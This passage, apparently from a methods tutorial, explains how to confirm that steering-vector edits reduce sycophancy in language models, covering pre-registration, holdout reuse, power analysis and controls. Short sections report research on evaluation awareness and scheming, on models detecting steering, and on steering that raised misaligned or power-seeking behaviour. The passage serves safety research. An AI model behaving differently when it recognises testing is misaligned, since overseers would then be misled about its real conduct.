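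Walsh and Barkett then checked whether steering could at least change how the model labelled each scenario. Steering at +100 raised the share of scenarios labelled as settled from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. However, the steering direction was built from all their pairs, including the 648 prompts on which they tested it, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. They therefore treat the check as diagnostic only and want it rerun with the training-only direction and corrected prompts.

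The overlap probably had little effect here. Along the training-only direction, the two halves of a pair were on average 417 units apart for training pairs and 413 for held-out validation pairs, so using a pair to build the direction barely increased its separation. The effect can be larger with fewer pairs. At the noise level implied by Braun's figures, a pair used to build a vector from 150 pairs would align with it about 16% more strongly than a new pair. A team can't be sure how much its own overlap matters without rebuilding the vector and rerunning the test.

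Lange and colleagues describe a subtler leak, in which the inventor of a method already knows the test data from other people's work. If a team chooses layer 14 because a paper reported success with that layer on the same public benchmark, the team has used the benchmark's results, even if it has never run a model on the benchmark.

### The debate on pre-registration

Pre-registration means depositing a dated plan with a registry before the study. It is increasingly common in medicine and psychology, but van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers that mentioned it in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP research. They argue that researchers without a plan make each decision based on the data, often without noticing that other data would have led them to decide differently. Exploratory work needs no registration, and researchers may depart from a plan if they report the change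 and the reason. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favour registered reports, where reviewers judge the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study whether the results are positive or negative.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports pre-registration, and Socart, who opposes it. Søgaard et al. assume that reviewers assess every plan, which makes registration more burdensome than depositing a file. They propose requiring pre-registration only for confirmatory research in areas where a false result could do serious harm, such as medical or legal decisions.

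Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most machine-learning experiments are exploratory but pass for confirmatory. Researchers typically introduce a new method and compare it with older ones that they know less well, on datasets they chose themselves. In one study the paper cites, almost any method for predicting survival times could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the measure and the way results were combined. Herrmann and colleagues ask for more exploratory and confirmatory research, and warn that routine significance tests can't make up for a poor design.

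Lange and colleagues examined 115 articles published in two biostatistics journals in 2023. None described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated explicit hypotheses. In 106 of the articles, the researchers evaluated a method they had proposed in the same article. The survey covers biostatistics, so it is only indirect evidence about machine learning. Lange and colleagues endorse the advice to treat all research as exploratory unless it explicitly claims to be confirmatory, but three of them also signed the paper that gave this advice, so the endorsement isn't independent.

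Lange and colleagues hold that inventors can rarely confirm the merits of their own method in the paper that introduces it. Inventors prefer their own method and know it better than its rivals. By this standard, even the hypothetical team's plan falls short. The objection is serious if the team claims that one kind of edit beats another, since it may have tuned the rival edit less carefully. The objection is weaker if the team claims only that one frozen vector lowers sycophancy on a certain kind of question, because the plan leaves few choices that the team's preference could bias. A test by another team would still be stronger evidence.

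### How strong the objections are

Socart complains that registration adds bureaucracy to a field that advances by running experiments quickly. This is fair if researchers have to wait for reviewers before they can start, but a dated plan for the last run is much less of a burden. The team needs to collect 2,000 answers to the confirmation questions, a quarter of what the sweep took, run the factual test and write a page. Exploration can go on as before. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, acknowledge that researchers may find it hard to predict a search over settings, and suggest registering the range of settings or the search method instead. Confirmation can also save time by stopping a false lead, as when Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs failed to reproduce a 5.4-point loss from their exploratory ones.

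A second worry is that researchers will turn to safe questions. Socart cites a study of multilingual BERT, a Google language model, that found knowledge transfers best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed all their findings in advance. Zeny replies that such work is exploratory and needs no plan. Socart answers that if registered studies seem more trustworthy, supervisors will encourage students to do those instead. This could happen, but neither side offers measurements from NLP. The survey of biostatistics articles suggests the opposite imbalance, with many new methods and few independent tests of old ones.

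Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish, because showing that a method never works means ruling out every way of using it. That is true of a method in general, but not of a single frozen setting. If the invented team gets a negative result, it can draw a conclusion as specific as it could from a success. It can conclude that this vector, at this strength, either doesn't reduce sycophancy by 4 points on such questions or does too much damage elsewhere.

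Søgaard and colleagues add that stricter checks reduce true discoveries along with false ones, and that mistakes in NLP usually do little harm because other researchers can correct them quickly. For behaviour edits, this supports requiring a registered plan only for some uses. A researcher looking for promising layers can do without one, but a company should register a plan before it relies on an edit to prevent harmful answers.

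The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can cheat. In the dialogue, the ancient Greek physician Hippocrates has ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could examine all ten, register whichever hypothesis fits, and then analyse the same soldiers again. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent this. The registration date shows only when the plan existed, and the team may have opened the data before then.

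A team can offer better proof by writing or collecting the confirmation questions after the plan's date. Socart objects that this allows only one registered study per dataset, which would be a heavy burden where data are expensive. For many behaviour tests, new questions are fairly cheap. The new questions should come from the same source as the old ones, or the team won't know whether a smaller gain reflects the winner's curse or a different kind of question.

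Researchers can also register several plans and mention only the one that succeeded. The Open Science Framework lets them keep a plan private for four years, and AsPredicted, another registry, lets them do so indefinitely. If a team privately registered plans to test ten useless edits, each with a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, it would have a 22% chance of getting at least one success to publish. Readers should ask whether a team registered other plans for the same project.

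Even a plan made in good faith covers only one way of analysing the data. Bell and Kampman recommend also reporting the results of all reasonable alternative analyses, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one choice.

### What happens when a team reuses fresh data

Suppose the confirmatory run fails, so the team changes the template and tests again on the same 1,000 questions. If the team tested five useless edits this way and reported the best, the expected apparent gain would be about 1.6 points, as in any small sweep. The error can be much larger when researchers use each score to design the next attempt.

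Imagine 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a person who knows none of the answers. She submits 100 lists of random guesses and learns the score of each. The best list will score about 54% by luck. She then reverses every list that scored below 50% and answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 lists. After the reversals, each list is right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote combines the small advantages. With k lists and n questions, its expected score is approximately

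Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 100 lists this gives 60%, although she would score 50% on any other questions. The false gain grows roughly with √k, whereas the luck of the best single list grows only with about √(log k).

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the same √k growth for leaderboard error on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. A team testing behaviour edits wouldn't overfit to its test scores on purpose, but an automatic optimiser that receives every score might come closer to doing so than a person would.

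### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets researchers consult held-out data many times.

1. The researchers work freely with a training set but can't see the held-out set.
2. They submit a measure that gives each data point a number from 0 to 1. For a behaviour edit this could be x, the change in the verdict, rescaled to that range.
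3. The algorithm computes the average of the measure on both sets.
4. If the two averages are close, it confirms this and reveals nothing else.
5. If they are far apart, the researchers have overfitted, and the algorithm returns the held-out average with random noise added. (The introduction to the paper has the training average here, which must be a slip, since the researchers can compute that themselves.)

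Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one data point can affect the output. If the data points are independent, the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with n, the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows no faster than n². KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) describes a simulation in which Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy of 50%.

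The guarantee describes how the limits grow with n, so it doesn't mean that 1,000 held-out questions allow a million overfitted attempts. Small data sets also make the comparison in step 4 unreliable. For the invented team, the gain has a standard error of 3.1 points on the selection set and 1.4 on the confirmation set, so the difference between them has a standard error of 3.4. Even for a setting chosen in advance, the two averages would differ by more than the 4-point threshold about a quarter of the time by chance alone. A higher threshold would miss the overstatements the team wants to catch.

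### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt had the narrower aim of getting an accurate score for only the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a loss, where lower is better, and a step size η.

1. Score the first submission on the hidden data, round the score to the nearest multiple of η, and publish it as the best so far.
2. Score each later submission on the same data.
3. If it beats the published best by more than η, round its score in the same way and publish it as the new best.
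4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a step size of 3 points, a team submitting sycophancy edits might see this:

| Submission | Sycophancy rate on the hidden questions | Rate shown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 60.4% | 60% |
| Edit A | 58.2% | 60% |
| Edit B | 55.4% | 54% |
| Edit C | 52.0% | 54% |
| Edit D | 50.1% | 51% |

The team learns nothing about edits A and C except that they didn't improve enough. This blocks the majority-vote trick, which depends on seeing small differences between scores. The published best can improve only about 1/η times and can take only about 1/η values each time, so the team can see only a limited number of different histories. Blum and Hardt prove their guarantee by bounding the error over all of these histories.

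For k submissions scored on n held-out examples, the error in the Ladder's published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the competitors choose what to submit. No method can do better than the order of √(log k / n). In a deliberate attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On real submissions to one Kaggle competition, which had little overfitting, the two leaderboards didn't differ significantly.

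The guarantee is weak for small gains. With 1,000 questions, ten submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of about 30 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take several million questions. This is a worst case, and the experiments suggest that real errors are far smaller, but a team can't cite the theorem as support for a 4-point gain. If competitors open several accounts, even more questions are needed. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number, ignoring logarithmic factors, at the number of accounts divided by the cube of the error, so halving the error takes eight times as many questions. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved on this with a randomised version, for which halving the error takes a little under six times as many.

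### Allowing a few attempts

A team that wants only a few attempts can use a simpler method based on another argument by Dwork and colleagues, who show that short answers reveal little about the held-out data. A colleague or a script holds the confirmation set and returns only "success" or "no success" for each attempt, and the team stops at the first success. The team can reach a fourth attempt only after three verdicts of "no success", so the chance of any false success in four attempts is at most four times the chance in one.

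To keep the total at 2.5%, the team allows 0.625% per attempt, so the measured gain must exceed 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96. On 1,000 questions, this raises the required gain from 2.8 to 3.5 points. An edit with a true gain of 4 points would then succeed on a given attempt 63% of the time instead of 81%. The team has to write the number of attempts and the higher required gain into its plan before the first attempt.

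## Testing the chosen setting on fresh data, with controls

In its written plan, the invented team commits to testing on 1,000 fresh questions. The team should base that number on the smallest gain that would matter to users, because a test with too few questions will probably miss a real effect.

### How many questions the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gain of a given size. At the usual two-sided 5% level, the measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. It will pass that mark 80% of the time if the true gain is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is about √(q/n), where q is the share of answers that change and d is the true gain, so

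n ≈ 7.85 × q / d²

In the sweep, q was 0.20. The last column below assumes that the team sized its test by the claimed gain of 8 points.

| True gain | Questions for 80% power | Power with only 245 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 245 | 80% |
| 4 points | 980 | 29% |
| 2.4 points | 2,700 | 13% |

If the true gain is the shrunken estimate of 2.4 points, a test with 245 questions would miss the effect about seven times out of eight. The measured gain has to exceed 5.6 points to count as a success, so the measured gain in every successful test would be more than twice the true gain. If teams published only their successes, the results of small confirmatory tests would again overstate the gain, which is the problem these tests are supposed to correct.

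A test needs more questions when some of them are related. The families of four in the earlier example made the standard error 1.58 times larger, so n has to grow by a factor of 1.58², or about 2.5. Detecting a 4-point difference then takes about 2,450 questions instead of 980.

### Reading the result

Suppose the unedited model gives 600 sycophantic answers to the 1,000 test questions and the edited model gives 570, because 115 answers improve and 85 get worse. The reduction is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.8, and the edit stays within its side-effect limits, so the result is a success under the plan.

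The result narrowly confirms the direction of the effect but not the claimed gain of 8 points, which lies outside the interval. The claim overstates the measured gain by 5 points, close to the 5.6 that the selection model predicted. The result does not settle whether the gain reaches 4 points, the smallest that matters to the team.

The team should report 3 points as the gain. It should not pool all 1,200 questions, which would give 3.8 points, because luck on the 200 selection questions helped this setting win. To use both results, the team can combine the fresh result with the shrunken estimate, weighting each by its precision. That gives 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

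Other results would have led to other verdicts. The plan's labels "success", "failure" and "unconfirmed" correspond to confirmed, refuted and inconclusive.

| Measured gain | 95% interval | Verdict | What the team can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 4.3 to 9.7 | Confirmed | The gain is at least 4 points |
| 3 points | 0.2 to 5.8 | Confirmed | There is a gain, but it may be too small to matter |
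| 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 | Inconclusive | There may be no gain, or one of 4 points |
| 0.5 points | −2.3 to 3.3 | Refuted | The gain is below 4 points |

An interval that includes zero shows that an edit fails only if it also excludes every gain that would matter. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, though researchers often read it as a refutation. A larger test can show that an edit works but gains less than the plan requires, which does count as a refutation. For example, if 4,000 questions gave a gain of 2 points, the interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4.

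If the team responds to an inconclusive result by adding another 1,000 questions and pooling them with the first set, a useless edit's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to almost 4%, because the team only adds questions when the first result was encouraging. Judging the second test on the new questions alone keeps the total chance below 3%. If the team wants to pool, it should write the second stage into the plan with a stricter threshold.

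### One vector and the recipe behind it

The 3-point result applies only to the frozen vector. To find out what users of the recipe can expect, the team builds five more vectors, each from new pairs, and tests them at the same layer and strength on the same 1,000 questions. With these vectors, the sycophancy rate falls by 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 points.

| Figure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
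| Gain of the frozen vector | 3 points (0.2 to 5.8) | This edit |
| Average gain of the five rebuilt vectors | 3 points | The recipe |
| Standard deviation of the five gains | 1.6 points | How much the recipe's results vary |
| Best of the five gains | 5 points | Neither, because it is the winner of a new sweep |

The standard error for the recipe is larger than the 0.7 points given by dividing 1.6 by √5, because all five vectors were tested on the same questions and an unlucky set would have affected all of them. If two vectors typically disagree on 10% of the verdicts, this shared error is about 1.2 points. Combining the two errors gives √(0.7² + 1.2²) = 1.4 points, no smaller than the standard error for the frozen vector alone. The team could reduce this to 0.9 points by testing each vector on its own 1,000 questions, but would have to write 4,000 more.

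The best prediction for a single vector built from the recipe is a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 2. Most vectors would help a little, and some would do nothing.

### A sycophancy study that locked its strengths

Kelkar and colleagues used much of this procedure to test whether a vector has to target sycophancy to reduce it. They took vectors for general roles, which other researchers had built by subtracting a model's activations as its default assistant from its activations while playing the role. Three roles were critical (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three were conformist (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). They compared these vectors with one built specifically to target sycophancy.

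Each of the 300 test questions states a user's opinion on a philosophical issue and offers two answers, one of which agrees with the user. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma is strongly biased towards option A. Their main measure was the sycophancy logit, the log probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer.

1. They divided the questions into a tuning half and a test half, keeping both orders of a question together.
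2. On the tuning half, they tried eight non-zero strengths for each vector and for ten random vectors. They picked the strength at which the vector's score was furthest from the random average in the expected direction.
3. They repeated this with five tuning seeds and locked the strength that won most often.
4. They measured every vector at its locked strength with three test seeds.
5. For each seed, they compared steered and unsteered scores question by question with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. They then applied a Holm correction.

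The Holm correction adjusts for testing many vectors at once. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With the 11 vectors tested on Gemma, the smallest must be below 0.05/11, the next below 0.05/10, and so on until one fails. This limits the chance of any false positive among the 11 to 5%. It doesn't adjust for choosing among eight strengths, so the researchers also needed the separate tuning half.

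The table shows changes relative to the unsteered models. Without steering, Gemma gave sycophantic answers 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The ± values are standard deviations across the ten random vectors.

| Vector | Gemma, logit | Gemma, rate | Qwen, logit | Qwen, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
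| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 ± 0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 ± 0.91 | −1.6 points |
| Random, at the purpose-built vector's strength | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −0.5 points | −1.10 ± 0.83 | −5.3 points |

The purpose-built vector and all three critical roles passed the corrected test with every seed on both models. On average, the critical roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's logit reduction on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Calculated from the sycophancy rate, the same comparison gives 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen, so the model on which the roles look weaker depends on the measure. The conformist roles did not reliably increase sycophancy on either model, although Qwen's high starting rate left little room for an increase.

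The three seeds changed the questions but not the vectors. Results varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.20 for the four vectors that worked. This is good evidence that each vector would do as well on similar questions, but not that a rebuilt vector would.

### How well the safeguards held

Within each seed, the tuning and test questions were separate. But the locked strength was chosen using the tuning halves of all five seeds, and a question in one seed's test half could be in another's tuning half. A later reconstruction from the released code showed 18 to 22 such questions among the 150 in each test half. Kelkar and colleagues therefore call the test "largely held-out". They have not measured the effect of the overlap, but it is probably small. The overlap covers 12% to 15% of the test questions, so at most about 15% of any overstatement from tuning could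 carry over. These counts assume that the original runs followed the released code, which could have been checked if a list of question hashes had been saved for each run.

The decision to leave four of the 11 vectors out of the main analysis, made after the results were in, may matter more. All four lowered sycophancy. Two of them, Scientist and Contrarian, are critical roles that passed the corrected test with every seed on both models. Steering towards these roles lowered sycophancy on Gemma, while steering away from them lowered it on Qwen. Including both would lower the critical roles' average reduction from 68% to 59% of the purpose-built vector's on Gemma, and from 98% to 92% on Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues report the omitted results in full and warn that leaving them out limits any general claim about critical roles.

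A larger doubt is that some of the effect on Qwen may come from pushing the activations at all, whatever the direction. On Qwen, the critical roles' reductions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 on Gemma. The purpose-built vector's reduction on Qwen was also only 1.0 beyond. Its rates look better, with 20.9 points removed against an average of 5.3 for random vectors of the same size, but the paper gives no spread for the random rates.

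Ten random vectors are too few to show, at the 5% level, that a vector works better than a random direction. If it worked no better, it would be equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so it would have a 1/11 (9%) chance of coming first. A comparison by rank needs 19 random vectors to lower that chance to 5%, and 39 to lower it to 2.5%. The same ten vectors also seem to have served as the reference for choosing the strengths, which would slightly favour the real vectors.

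### What each control rules out

The highly significant results on Qwen show that steering clearly lowered the sycophancy score, but the weak comparison with random vectors makes it less clear that the drop depended on which direction was used. A control is a run that would produce the same gain if some other explanation were true, so a team needs one for each explanation it wants to rule out.

The last column shows what the invented team might find on its 1,000 fresh questions, where its own vector gained 3 points.

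| Control | Explanation it tests | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, run again | The gain is ordinary noise between runs | 0.1 points |
| 19 random directions of equal size | Any push of this size would do | 0.4 points on average, 1.9 at most |
| Vector for a formal tone | Any vector made this way would do | 0.7 points |
| Plain prompt | An instruction would do as well | 4.5 points |
| Fluency check | The edit damages the answers | 12 answers fail, limit 30 |

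The first three controls and the fluency check support the vector. The plain prompt did at least as well as the vector, so the team has a real effect but no reason yet to prefer steering to prompting. If the prompt and the vector lead to different verdicts on a fifth of the questions, the 1.5-point difference between them has a standard error of 1.4 points.

The run without the edit should go through the same code, with the steering step active and the strength at zero. If the steering step changes the answers even at zero strength, the code has an error that the team would otherwise count as an effect of the vector. The random directions take the most computation, since testing 19 of them on 1,000 questions requires 19,000 answers, more than twice as many as the sweep.

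### Random directions of equal size

To make a random control, the team draws every entry of a vector from a normal distribution and rescales the vector to the steering vector's length times the steering strength. It then adds the random vector at the same layer and token positions as the steering vector.

A random-vector control is useless if the vector has the wrong strength. Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether steered Qwen still answered factual questions correctly, and included a random vector as a control. They ran it at a strength of 2,000, a value left over from the Gemma runs, although the role vectors needed only 200. The model produced only repetitive text, so the test doesn't show how a random vector at 200 would affect its answers. They point out this mismatch themselves.

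Researchers who add several vectors at once have to match their random controls to the length of the sum. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features. They suppressed three features together in Qwen3 1.7B, each at a strength of 500. The sum had a length of about 955, so they compared it with random directions scaled to 1,000.

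Joint suppression and the random directions changed the activations by about the same amount, but joint suppression filled recipes and repair instructions with placeholder words. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 texts (9.7%) under joint suppression and 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) across 50 random directions. The 95% intervals don't overlap, but they were calculated as if texts written for the same prompt were independent, and the experiment used only six prompts. The researchers found the same contrast in two other models, so the choice of prompts is less likely to explain the difference.

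Random directions also damage the model. At this size, they removed about a third of the variety in its vocabulary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compare the kind of damage, and don't treat a random direction as equivalent to no edit. For the same reason, a gain that matches the random average may be a real effect of disturbing the model rather than noise. Anyone who used the edit would then get both the gain and the disturbance.

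### Vectors from other contrasts

Unlike a steering vector, a random direction isn't derived from real text, so the model's activations may rarely vary along it. A control vector built by the same method from another contrast, such as formal and informal writing, matches the steering vector more closely.

The choice of control vector may matter if a model can react to the intervention itself. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when a steering vector had been added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training. Detection also worked on vectors from other methods when their directions resembled those of contrastive activation addition. A model without this training may not detect steering, but if it did react, a vector from another contrast would be more likely than a random one to reveal the reaction.

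The most informative comparison is often with a rival explanation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examines evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Steering OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with features related to scheming raised its evaluation awareness, but features related to sycophancy raised it by a similar amount. This makes the case for a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness much weaker.

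Comparing a vector with controls built from other contrasts can also show that its direction matters. Ivanov, in *igor ivanov s shortform*, quotes Anthropic's account of an audit in which it suppressed evaluation awareness inside one of its Claude models. One vector, built from the contrast between testing and conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the other awareness vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. The results from the random controls make it unlikely that the increase came from a general disturbance to the model. However, Anthropic singled out this vector because its effect was the largest of several, so the effect may be overstated and needs to be measured on new scenarios.

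Researchers can also split a vector into parts and test each one. A comment on *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* does this for a vector that makes a model behave as if a program were grading it. At a strength of 0.3, the full vector raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33. The part representing the evaluator raised it to 42, the part representing the grading criterion lowered it to 13, and a random vector raised it to 24. This suggests the evaluator part causes the effect, but the commenter calls the work rushed. The commenter also tested only one random vector, so its 5-point rise may not be typical.

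### A plain prompt

A prompt is the easiest alternative to steering, and it can be hard to beat. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker more often when it appears to be under evaluation. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. The steering vectors worked less well, even after a search for the best steering method.

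The wording of the prompt also mattered. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A team that tried only this wording might wrongly conclude that prompting fails. In Panickssery and colleagues' work, however, the system prompt did reduce sycophancy less than the vector.

A fair comparison requires tuning the prompt as thoroughly as the vector. The hypothetical team searched 40 settings for its vector, so it should also try a range of prompts on the same selection set, freeze the best one and test it on the same fresh questions. The team can use the prompt's result to judge whether steering is worth using, but not whether the vector works.

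### Coherence and side effects

A damaged model may stop agreeing with users because it no longer answers properly. This damage may not show up in a test that compares only two answer letters. The score moves towards an even split between the letters, and if the model started at 84% sycophantic, that looks like a large improvement. Kelkar and colleagues flagged settings where this seemed to happen, and noted that they did not measure how much probability the model gave to anything other than the two letters.

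A model may break at a lower steering strength than the one needed to change its behaviour. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* steered models of several sizes towards a wrong factual answer and scored their coding ability at each strength. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no strength was usable for them. The coding test had only five questions, enough to detect a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

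Automatic checks miss some kinds of damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that detectors for loops and abnormal length reported no failures in settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Measuring the text's probability under the unsteered model didn't help, because repeated phrases can be highly probable. They added a measure of word variety and re-examined every setting. A team should do the same and read a sample of answers, preferably without knowing which came from the edited model.

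A coherent model can still overcorrect, for instance by disagreeing with everything. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tests for this by steering Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of prompts. The first set has 120 prompts for each target behaviour (refusal in one experiment, disagreement in another), and steering should produce that behaviour. The second has 100 unrelated prompts that don't call for the behaviour, and steering should not change the answers. For a sycophancy edit, the equivalent of the second set is questions in which the user is right.

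Kelkar and colleagues tried this on Qwen with eight true and eight false claims. The original keyword scorer gave the purpose-built vector 9 out of 16, the unsteered model 12 and Skeptic 13, which made Skeptic look safer. An AI reviewer later graded the saved answers by whether the correct fact was visible and gave all three 16 out of 16. The keyword scorer had marked correct answers wrong because they contained phrases such as "As an AI".

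Sixteen correct answers out of 16 are also weak evidence of safety. An edit that caused errors on 17% of such claims would get all 16 right one time in twenty. The reviewer also knew which vector had produced each answer, and the saved text stopped at 500 characters in 99 of 144 cases. The invented team's limit of a 2-point loss on 1,000 factual questions is much stricter. If the edit switched 5% of the answers between right and wrong, the measured loss would have a standard error of 0.7 points, and an edit with a true loss of 3 points would stay within the limit about 8% of the time.

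### Selecting and testing on one pool of questions

The procedure so far requires the team to choose one setting before it opens the confirmation set. A team with several good candidates may want to use the fresh questions both to choose among them and to estimate the result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They developed it for searches over instructions and other prompting methods, but the arithmetic does not depend on the kind of edit.

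1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Score every candidate on a pool of questions that the search never used.
3. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Turn each candidate's score on the scoring half, s, into a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), so that the weights add up to 1. This is called a softmax.
5. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half using these weights.
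6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new random divisions, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
7. Compute a confidence interval with a bootstrap over questions.

Repeating the division takes almost no extra compute, because it reuses the scores from step 2. It also makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky division.

A question affects the estimate directly when it falls in the held-out half and through the weights when it falls in the scoring half, so the bootstrap has to account for both. SIREN calculates each question's total contribution, multiplies the contributions by random numbers from a normal distribution, and records how far the estimate moves. Doing this 2,000 times gives the interval without another search.

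The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top-scoring setting. Suppose three settings produce non-sycophantic answers at rates of 48%, 47% and 44% on the scoring half, and 45%, 46% and 43% on the held-out half. With τ = 0.01, the weights are 72%, 27% and 1%, and the estimate is 45.2%. With τ = 1, the value in the main experiments, each setting gets about a third of the weight and the estimate is 44.7%, nearly the plain average. Scores between 0 and 1 are too close together for a softmax at τ = 1 to separate them, so the estimate is what someone would expect from picking a setting from the shortlist almost at random.

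### What SIREN achieved on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They searched for better prompts for eleven open models, using either random search or DSPy, a framework that optimises instructions and examples. They ran the searches for each model at four token budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million, giving 44 cases for each combination of subject and search method.

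They compared SIREN with two simpler ways of reporting. One reports the highest score any candidate gets on the whole pool. The other picks the best candidate on one half of the pool and reports its score on the other half. Each cell gives the average difference from a reference value in percentage points, followed by the number of cases in which the method correctly judged whether the tuned prompts beat the default.

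| Subject and search | Highest score | Single split | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06, 21 of 44 | +1.48, 35 of 44 | −0.01, 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43, 33 of 44 | −0.37, 31 of 44 | −0.05, 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90, 15 of 44 | +1.73, 20 of 44 | +0.08, 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01, 40 of 44 | +0.43, 35 of 44 | −0.20, 40 of 44 |

The reference used for these figures favours SIREN, which comes far closer to it than the highest score does. Zhang and colleagues computed the reference by applying SIREN's own weighting to 100,000 random divisions of the same scores. SIREN uses ten divisions, so it was bound to come close. The highest score estimates the performance of the single best candidate, which should be above the near-average that SIREN estimates.

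Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the correct direction in 165 of 176 cases. The large differences in the table therefore come mostly from the choice of what to estimate. Selection caused little overstatement here, but a lot in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection questions.

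The evidence for SIREN's intervals is better. In simulations with candidates of nearly equal quality, 95% intervals contained the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with softmax weights, but only 89.8% of the time when the method picked one winner. Softmax weights change smoothly, but when the method picks one winner and two candidates are almost tied, a single question can change which one wins, and the bootstrap can't account for such a jump.

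The mathematical guarantee has several limits that matter for a behaviour edit:

- It takes the finished search and the shortlist as given. It doesn't say what another search, or a vector rebuilt from new examples, would achieve.
- It applies to the weighted choice. A team that publishes only the top setting has no guarantee for that setting's score.
- It requires independent questions and holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the pool grows.
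- It doesn't cover a team that sees the result and goes back to searching.

With one candidate on the shortlist, the weight is 1 and SIREN becomes an ordinary average over fresh questions. The hypothetical team wants to publish a single vector, so the ordinary test suits it better. SIREN suits a team that has a few candidates, wants to know how the group performs and doesn't have enough questions to use separate sets for choosing and testing. Such a team should fix τ in its plan before seeing the scores, because changing it afterwards would change what the estimate means.

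## Whether a gain carries over to other benchmarks and models

The hypothetical team has confirmed a gain of 3 points on 1,000 fresh questions. These questions came from the same source as the 200 used to choose the setting, so both sets share a template, answer format and scoring method. Suppose every question includes a fictional user who gives her profession and states an opinion. If the vector works only with that wording, or mainly removes a phrase that the judge scores as agreement, the gain will still appear on fresh questions of this kind, however many the team tests.

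### Changing one thing at a time

To find out how far the gain extends, the team can repeat the test with one feature changed and the others kept the same. If the team changed everything at once and the gain disappeared, it wouldn't know which change was responsible.

| Step | What the team does | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New wording | Rewrites the same questions without the profession, or puts the opinion elsewhere | The vector depends on the template |
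| 2. New answer format | Asks for free text if the test was multiple choice, or the reverse | The edit changes letters or phrases more than behaviour |
| 3. Another benchmark | Uses sycophancy questions that other researchers wrote | The edit affects only some forms of sycophancy |
| 4. Another model | Builds a new vector and chooses its setting again | The recipe depends on the model |
| 5. Unrelated abilities | Measures knowledge, coding, refusals and answer length | The edit has side effects |

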